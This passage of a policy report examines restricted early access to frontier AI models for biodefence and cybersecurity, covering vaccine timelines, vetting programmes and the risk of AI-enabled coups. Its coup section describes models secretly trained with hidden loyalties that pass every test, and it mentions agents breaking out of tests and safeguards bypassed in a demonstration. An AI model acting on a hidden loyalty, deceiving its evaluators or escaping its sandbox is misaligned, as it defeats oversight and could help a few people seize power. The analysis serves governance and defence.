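| Attackers have a comparable model | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| Work on the vaccine starts | Day 0 | Day 200 |
| Vaccine ready | Day 100 | Day 300 |
| Factories have supplied everyone | Day 220 | Day 420 |

In the first case, the developer guesses correctly and meets a very ambitious goal, but the country still finishes 40 days after the lead ends. In the second, the disease spreads for 100 days before anyone gets a dose. The second case is more realistic for a deliberate attack, because attackers can avoid diseases that have a vaccine.

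A faster model would help less than one might expect. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Britain authorised its first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the sequence was published. In the first case above, a model that saved ten days of design work would bring the finish forward to day 210. Factories that made 1.5 million doses a day would bring it forward to day 180, when the lead ends.

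Defenders would therefore do better to spend much of a head start on measures that work against many diseases. OpenAI's plan mentions better respirators and cleaner indoor air, and a government could also agree on trial sites and factory contracts before it needs them. These measures would keep working after attackers caught up and would also protect people from natural outbreaks. CEPI's work with OpenAI includes Ebola vaccines, where the access is useful whether or not any attacker has a similar model.

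The end of defenders' lead also matters less in biology than in software. A criminal can run a new exploit the same day, but someone who wants to cause an outbreak still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes physical access as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. This gives defenders some extra time, but nobody knows how much.

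### How much the models help an attacker

Restricting a model slows useful research, so it matters how dangerous the model would be without restrictions. A randomised trial published in 2026 gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had the internet without AI. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

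This is only somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to four and five people. By a standard statistical calculation, that result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The trial also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence of how much a model could help a trained biologist. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable.

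For newer models, most of the public evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Later, in September, it judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which is generally available with safeguards, had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

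The trial and the CB-1 judgements can both be right. A novice who failed with a 2025 model might succeed with a much better one, and a company that treats a model as dangerous may be acting before it has proof. But Anthropic decides whether its own models meet the CB-1 threshold, and it presumably has a commercial reason to prefer the answer that brings fewer restrictions.

Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning behind the CB-2 judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the judgement depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May, before Mythos 5 came out. Tests that rely on scarce experts are hard for others to repeat, so the judgement deserves less confidence than a result that several laboratories have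 reproduced.

### OpenAI's programmes

In June 2025, OpenAI said it would train its public models to give high-level explanations while withholding detailed steps that a novice could misuse, and would develop rules for giving vetted institutions "maximally helpful models". It also planned a biodefence summit in July for government researchers and non-profit groups. That July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" in biology, meaning that the model could help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. The "High" threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1.

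OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can get in the way of well-intentioned researchers. It reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls before approving access. A separate tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biology after they explain what they do and how they plan to use the models.

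OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, on 16 April for business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Customers must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff working in secure systems.

On 29 May, OpenAI added two access routes for defenders (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). Under Rosalind Biodefense, the company pays for access for people building defensive tools, such as DNA screening or early detection. The other route is for selected US and allied government bodies with approved missions in public health or biodefence. OpenAI limits work under this second route to defined projects and authorised users, and experts must review the scientific results. Approved uses exclude dangerous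 gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful.

### Anthropic's slower route

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's original biology filters broadly enough to catch harmless questions, because it did not want to delay the model for everyone else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that new filters had reduced these interruptions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Doctors could get more help with clinical questions, but a weaker model still answered requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Public health agencies could probably use the new version to plan for an outbreak, but vaccine developers still couldn't use it for their main work.

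Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions that month. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists with these subscriptions would still have to use the weaker Opus models for professional work. Anthropic was working with the US government to set up an access programme for Mythos models and had just enrolled the first participants.

This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals looser biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. By late November, vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2. The safeguards matter more than the choice of model, as in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in developing treatments, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 per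 cent.

These were the main arrangements as of early December:

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with legitimate research, misuse controls and secure systems; worldwide since 11 September | OpenAI's specialised biology model |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools, worldwide | GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense, with technical support |
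| OpenAI's government access | Selected US and allied bodies with approved missions | GPT-Rosalind for defined projects |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's general models for biology |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life science professionals | Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

### Who went first, and what they have produced

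These programmes all restrict who may use a model, but none guarantees that defenders get it before other approved users. With GPT-Rosalind, drug companies got access before public health bodies. OpenAI named Amgen and Moderna as customers at the April launch and opened the government route six weeks later. It was already working with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but that is a research laboratory, not a public health body, and the project was about designing proteins and catalysts.

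By early December, neither company appeared to have named a public health agency that received a model before other vetted users. The announcement of the government route named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins laboratory and CEPI, none of which is a public health agency. Some agencies may have had access without saying so. Executive Order 14409 doesn't address early access for biosecurity, since it covers only cyber capabilities.

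If the purpose of early access is to prepare the public for an outbreak, an agency that plans for diseases nobody has caught yet should not have to wait longer for a model than a commercial customer. Drug companies have the laboratories and staff to use a model, which is a practical reason to start with them. But they mostly develop products they can sell, and there may be little market for a vaccine against such a disease.

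So far, participants have mostly described plans. In the May announcement, Fourth Eon looked forward to testing GPT-Rosalind, Livermore was examining how AI could help its scientists, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory intended to build the model into its platform. Neither company seems to have published an example of a vaccine, diagnostic test or screening update that defenders finished because of early access. This is unsurprising after six months, since a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to American approval. As of April, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the last large tests before approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

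In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-Rosalind, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics gave the model unpublished RNA sequences and compared its answers with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what sequences do and around the 84th at designing them, so a single attempt would probably do worse. GPT-Rosalind also beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on 6 of 11 other research tasks. The specialised model seems useful, but its lead over the general one is modest, and these results don't show that anybody is better prepared for an outbreak.

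OpenAI's plan suggests a more useful measure, which is whether the tools improve readiness in preparedness exercises. An agency could run the same simulated outbreak with two teams, give only one of them the model, and compare how quickly each team recognises the disease and how many of its decisions experts later judge to be mistakes. This exercise could produce results within weeks, long before a vaccine trial would.

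### Access to specialised biological tools

Much of the AI used in biology consists of specialised tools for jobs such as predicting a protein's shape. These tools come from universities and other developers rather than from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers who publish a tool in full lose control of it, as developers of open-weight models do.

Carter and Butchello published their framework for these tools through the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, after interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Like the three-level differential access scheme for cyber tools, it ties restrictions to risk. It has four levels, and developers should openly release only tools at the first, where the potential for misuse is very low. At the other levels, users have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks as the risk rises.

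The framework also takes account of how much of a tool the user receives. A tool has three main parts:

- The code describes how the model works, but someone still has to train it.
- The training data, together with the code, lets a skilled person with enough computing power build an equivalent model.
- The weights are the result of training, and anyone who has them and the code can run the full model without oversight.

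A developer can instead keep all three and offer structured access over the internet. Carter and Butchello would allow easier checks for this than for a download. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anybody can use a hosted version, and academics and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

This approach could give a small laboratory access to a tool that it would never get permission to download. But a university group may not have the money to host a tool after its research grant ends, so the framework asks funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. The framework was still a proposal in early 2026. A month after its publication, Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that NTI would next define the risk levels clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the idea.

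### Can anyone vet the world's biologists?

Vetting biologists is harder than vetting security firms. A security firm can often show that it owns the server it wants to test, or that the owner has agreed. Biologists have no equivalent proof, because the same experiment can serve defense or attack, and checking a researcher's identity doesn't show how they will use the results. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

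Institutions are also an imperfect guide. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked researchers whose work might have contributed to biological weapons. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to both civilian and military institutions, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The researchers also tried to hide the purpose of their work. Business Standard reported some scepticism about Anthropic's findings, and a request that looks alarming to a company may be ordinary research. But the case shows how a platform with respectable customers can give people the developer has never checked access to a model, much as a vendor's account let outsiders use Mythos Preview.

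People who run or design access schemes have several replies. OpenAI mostly approves organisations, which have to control their own staff, and it can narrow or withdraw access later. It extended GPT-Rosalind from the United States to the rest of the world after five months, so it evidently thinks vetting on this scale is possible. But, as with its cyber programme, it hasn't announced how many organisations it rejected or later removed.

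Carter and Butchello point out that biologists already accept such checks. People who want human genome data generally have to meet strict criteria, and users of GISAID, a database of virus sequences, must provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. An email address would be far too weak a check for a model that could help design a pathogen, but it might be enough for a low-risk tool that the developer hosts and monitors. Carter and Butchello also want clear, consistent criteria that don't exclude legitimate researchers in unusual circumstances, such as those outside large universities.

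CEPI plans to make vetting one of several protections for the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI system it is developing. Besides managing access, it plans to store data in separate places, add safeguards to the models and possibly have an automatic agent watch for misuse. This is sensible because the other protections can stop someone who gets past vetting, but CEPI was still working out the details.

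The objection is strongest for individual researchers who want help with the riskiest work. It is much weaker for a national health agency or an established vaccine institute, whose staff and facilities a developer can check with other governments. Many of the agency's tasks, such as reading clinic reports and planning mask distribution, are also not dangerous and need little vetting. A better filter could allow them for every health agency, including those with no ties to an American company.

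## Exclusive access and the concentration of power

A developer can check a health agency's staff and facilities, and an identity check may keep a criminal out of a cyber programme. Vetting gives much less protection against people who are entitled to use a model and want to use it to take power. They could include a head of government or the chief executive of the company that built the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI more capable than human experts could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize control of a state, including a long-established democracy.

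They name four abilities that would help: designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak mostly concern hacking, so their record is relevant to only part of the argument.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Today nobody can seize a country alone. A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs soldiers to surround the parliament, officials to keep paying the soldiers, and engineers to take hostile broadcasters off the air. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn a journalist.

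Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey the president even when he breaks the law. He would then no longer need anyone's cooperation. A president could openly order that the systems follow his instructions and defend the change as more efficient.

Hidden loyalties are more likely to start inside a company. An executive could have a model trained to behave normally in every test but serve him when a real opportunity came. That model would help train its successor and pass the loyalty on. The army might later buy drones controlled by a descendant of the original model, test them thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

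A few people may also have capabilities that nobody else has. Once AI does most AI research, the leading company could pull far ahead of its rivals, and its leaders could keep the best models to themselves on security grounds. They could then develop weapons without employees who might blow the whistle, or hack military robots and take control of them. Davidson and colleagues point out that some past coups needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, since inspectors would have weaker tools than the people they inspect.

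The argument is weakest where taking power requires physical force, because a model that can break into any network still can't occupy a parliament, and armies in 2026 consist mainly of people who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect the most danger where one project is far ahead of its competitors or where armed forces use fully autonomous systems. Public tests from 2026 don't show one company far ahead in hacking, as GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack only weeks after Mythos Preview did. However, a company could have a larger lead with a model it hasn't shown to anyone.

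### What early access changes

A developer's leaders have access to a new model before any outside defender does. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced Glasswing. AISI's directors have warned that companies may never release some of their models. Vetting outside users doesn't limit insiders' access, because the executives who choose those users already have the model.

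Giving the model to defenders makes access less exclusive. Glasswing's launch partners, for example, included Google, which competes directly with Anthropic. Defenders also fix software that someone plotting a coup would need to break into, and a patch to an operating system hinders the developer's own executives as well as foreign spies. Early access for defence therefore makes a coup by hacking harder, but it does not protect against a coup that relies on persuasion or on an army that is already automated.

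Early access adds to the danger when the first users all answer to one person. The NSA had Mythos Preview about two months before CISA did, and Executive Order 14409 offers the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. An agency could much more plausibly use those 30 days to break into the computers of an opposition party or a newspaper, and keep whatever it found, than to carry out a coup, which seems far-fetched. Davidson and colleagues also worry about gradual gains like this, in which leaders build up power until they can act openly.

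A government can also take access away from others. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Commerce Department's order in June, some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the older preview model while ENISA lost access. A week later, the government cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). Nothing suggests that officials wanted to hoard the model, but a less scrupulous administration could use the same powers to leave only its own agencies and allies with access. At the June panel reported by Broadband Breakfast, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that a future administration could turn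 the order's voluntary process into a system of official approval.

### Sharing capabilities with independent bodies

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. A second body with the same model can recognise what the first is doing and defend against it.

This works only if the bodies are independent. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an abuse and would report any abuse it noticed. With three independent bodies, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and with five it is about 83 per cent. But if all five answer to a president who can silence them together, the extra four add very little. The NSA and CISA are separate agencies with different jobs, but both belong to the executive branch, so giving the model to both is weak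 protection against abuse by a president.

The need for secrecy makes access harder to share, because each additional body that receives it is another possible source of leaks, though hosted access reduces that risk. In practice, delay has been the bigger problem. Disputes over the type and scope of ENISA's access took up part of its long wait for Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

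Britain's AISI had a better relationship with the developers, but Anthropic still left it out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave that model to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An outside body can hardly check a developer or the White House if either can end its access, so this remedy probably needs a legal right to the model and a deadline for providing it.

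### Access for legislatures and courts

Most constitutions rely on legislatures and courts to restrain the executive. Davidson and colleagues want these bodies to have capable AI and people who understand it. Suppose an agency tells a legislative committee that a model can't identify a protest's organisers from phone records. A committee with access to the same model could test this claim on invented records instead of having to take the agency's word.

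Congress has mostly received briefings. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to an Axios report relayed in Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Members also watched a demonstration of models whose safeguards had been bypassed, and one called it "very scary". Briefings can persuade legislators that a problem is serious, but the company chooses what to show them.

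The Senate's own rules keep its staff from using more advanced AI tools. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reported in September that staff could use three chat products, from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, had not authorised agents such as Codex or Claude Code, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. The approved tools could not reach Senate email or shared folders on their own. Officials were vetting more advanced tools for specific uses but gave no timetable.

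Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that security was often a pretext, since large companies use these tools with sensitive customer data. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute took the risk of leaked data seriously but thought the Senate's incentives held back progress more. The Senate has good reason for caution after a year in which agents broke out of several tests. But staff could learn a good deal at little risk by trying an agent on a separate computer that holds only public documents. They would also need a promise that the supplier could not read their requests, since the committee might be investigating that supplier.

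Secrecy limits what legislators can do even with good tools. On 3 August, two months after the order, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain, in an unclassified reply, how it decides to limit access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that they called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and wanted Congress to write the process into law. Because the senators did not know how the process worked, they could not check whether anyone was abusing it.

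The same problem is harder for courts. A judge can appoint an expert to rerun an agency's requests on the same model, but only after somebody has brought a case, and the victim of a secret operation may never know they have one. Courts are also slow. Anthropic needed more than five months to win its case in California, and by then it had released a new generation of models. Access would help a court punish an abuse or stop a long-running one, but it would do little against a seizure of power that took only a few days.

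### Logging and rules against helping a coup

If a model's operator records each request and who made it, someone else can later check for abuse. Davidson and colleagues want such controls to hold even against a company's senior executives, who could otherwise ask a less restricted model for help and delete the record.

The arrangements of 2026 fall well short of this. Anthropic can't see the monitoring scores on Claude Gov, so the Defense Department has to monitor itself. Organisations exempt from Anthropic's data retention could keep that exemption when they joined the verification programme in October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). If such an organisation's account is linked to an attack, Anthropic can't review its past requests.

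Somebody also has to read the logs in time to act. OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face attack. Ten members of the House cited that delay in September and wrote that the country could not depend on "self-selected public reporting" by the companies, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. An intruder in an election office could finish in much less than a week. Logs are therefore more useful for deterring and punishing abuse than for stopping it. For logs to deter or punish abuse by a secret agency, a copy would have to go immediately to somebody outside the agency's chain of command, perhaps sealed until a judge allowed an inspector to open it.

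Rules built into the model work much faster, because a model trained on them can refuse immediately. Davidson and colleagues want developers to state in their models' guidelines and in government contracts that AI must not help anyone seize power unlawfully, plant a hidden loyalty or bypass security. Secrecy impedes this remedy less than the others, because the training still applies on a classified network that the developer cannot monitor.

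A rule against helping with an unlawful seizure of power works only if the model can recognise one. A president who postpones an election will have a lawyer's memo calling the decision legal, and a plotter can split the work into requests that each look like routine staff planning. A model that refused too readily could also fail a government during a real emergency. Somebody who controls the training can remove the rule, so Davidson and colleagues also want several independent groups to test whether models follow their guidelines and to look for hidden loyalties.

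Such a rule seems compatible with the "any lawful use" language that Pete Hegseth demanded, since a coup is not a lawful use. But the Washington court interpreted supply chain risk broadly, with no exception for a model that refuses illegal requests. Congress could add one fairly easily.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader might remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They reply that one person can't remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. This reply is plausible for protections that someone else controls, such as a log kept by a court, but much weaker for a company policy that the chief executive can rewrite.

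### Choosing winners in the security market

Exclusive access can also give a company power over a market, a danger that is less dramatic but has more evidence behind it. In its "kingmakers" article, Axios argued that cybersecurity firms long gained their advantage from talent, data and infrastructure, and now gain it partly from access to models. Selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals while selling those capabilities to others. A security firm without access has to explain to customers why its rival has a tool that it doesn't.

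The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that exclusive access favours large firms whether a company or a regulator chooses who gets it. Large firms can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and publicists to help them win a place, and the first firms to get access tend to set the standards others must meet. The institute points out that Glasswing heavily favoured large, well-known companies, many of which were also in OpenAI's first group for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

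Later events lend this some support. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, mainly the large companies have read the unpublished White House framework, and its preview largely left out open-source developers. Glasswing members moved to the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme without a new review for the models they already used, while newcomers have to apply. Anthropic also limits customers on its smaller subscription plans to Defense Access, the lowest tier, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

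The tier makes a large difference to what a customer can do. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, five times each, with the safeguards set for different users:

| Access | Attempts that met a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

A testing firm, an independent researcher and a hospital supplier all have the same model. With Red Team Access, the firm could offer clients realistic attacks that the researcher, who can't apply for that tier, mostly couldn't match with Claude. The test covers only attacks, so it doesn't show a similar disadvantage for the supplier, which wants to search its own code. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic's generally available models can still do that.

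R Street's own evidence complicates its case. It cites Aisle, a security company, which found that eight out of eight cheap open-weight models, one costing 11 cents per million tokens, could detect one of the best-known flaws Mythos found. However, Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they didn't have to search a whole operating system for it. If such models are nearly as good as Mythos, companies outside Glasswing lost little. If Mythos is much better, they lost more, but a general release would also have given criminals more. The losses were probably smaller for firms that look for ordinary bugs and larger for firms that write exploits.

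The developers reply that they started with large firms for defensive reasons and have since widened access to smaller ones. ArmorCode, a security company much smaller than Glasswing's best-known partners, joined the verification programme in August, according to *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026).

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" and asks governments to set security requirements for developers and for those who host, deploy and use their models. These requirements would shift some decisions from private companies to governments, though large developers can meet them more easily than small ones.

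A list of members can't settle this argument. The largest software makers protect the most people, so a developer that cared only about defence would have chosen many of the same partners as one that cared only about large customers. Glasswing partners used the access heavily, finding at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, but that count doesn't show how many they would have found with a public model.

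Better evidence would come from comparing firms that differ mainly in size or in how much business they do with the developer. If two companies make records software for the same number of hospitals, and the one that buys more from the developer regularly gets access first, the charge of favouritism is strong. Developers could publish acceptance rates and waiting times by size of applicant without naming anyone. To assess market power, Axios suggests watching whether firms with access produce research and products that others can't match. A researcher could compare security firms admitted in April with similar firms admitted in October, count the contracts each group won in between, and check whether any gap later closed. A lasting gap would mean that six months of early access had helped determine which firms succeeded in the market.

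### Would wider access be safer?

The R Street Institute wants open, market-based access to the best models. It argues that, for example, a bank would have the advantage over an attacker with the same AI, because the bank can scan its private source code and repair flaws permanently, while the attacker has to search from the outside.

This argument is persuasive for a bank with good engineers and its own code. It is much less persuasive for a hospital that runs open-source components, because an attacker can read that code too and may find a flaw before the hospital installs the patch. A general release without safeguards would have let criminals search the same code while most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were apparently still unpatched.

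However, restricting access doesn't prevent this for long. Castro estimated at the June panel that China was three to six months behind and would have the technology whatever the United States did. The stronger argument for wide access is therefore about when to end a restriction. Davidson and colleagues also don't call for giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities. Several independent holders are enough to end a monopoly, and each additional one adds less protection against a coup but still some risk of a leak.

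### Four arrangements compared

The choice looks different depending on whether one fears criminals or the people in charge. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases of 2026, for a model that can write and run new exploits:

| Who has the model | Misuse by outsiders | Abuse by insiders | Chance of detecting abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Low, unless somebody steals the model | High | Low |
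| Several public bodies | Fairly low | Moderate, if they answer to different authorities | Fairly high, if they can report one another |
| Many vetted users | Moderate | Frequent but mostly small | Good for users, poor for the developer's own staff |
| Everyone | High without safeguards, lower with them | Lowest advantage over the public | Moderate on a hosted service, very low with open weights |

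Limiting access to a single agency leaves the fewest logins to protect. It also comes closest to the arrangement Davidson and colleagues fear, because no other body has the tools to recognise an abuse and secrecy rules discourage staff from reporting it. Such exclusive access might be defensible for a few days, or for a single finding such as an attack on encryption, but it is a poor arrangement for a general hacking tool held for months.

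Giving access to several public bodies is better than giving it to one only if at least one of them is outside the executive. A workable group might include a cyber defence agency, a testing institute with a legal right to access and a technical office that works for the legislature. Foreign bodies such as AISI are independent of the president, but in September they were also the easiest to exclude.

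When many vetted users have access, one bad employee can do less damage to a country than a rogue spy chief could, but there are many more employees. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a developer's decision to admit a company doesn't show that the company is ready to use a frontier model safely. The contractor who helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview is an example. The developer can watch all these users and compare their behaviour, which a single agency can't do, but nobody in this arrangement watches the developer.

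General release removes most of insiders' advantage over the public, although the developer will already be using its next model. Releasing the weights ends the developer's control over the model, but it lets independent researchers examine the model for hidden loyalties, which is very hard to do when they can only reach it through a hosted service.

For a new model with strong offensive capabilities, the most sensible plan is probably to give access first to several public bodies and a limited number of vetted defenders, then release the model generally, with safeguards, on a date the developer can't keep postponing. This protects fairly well against criminals, and it protects against a president better than giving one agency exclusive use would. It doesn't cover the weeks when only the company has the model. Covering them would require an outside inspector to see the logs of how the company's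 staff, including its chief executive, use the model from the first day.
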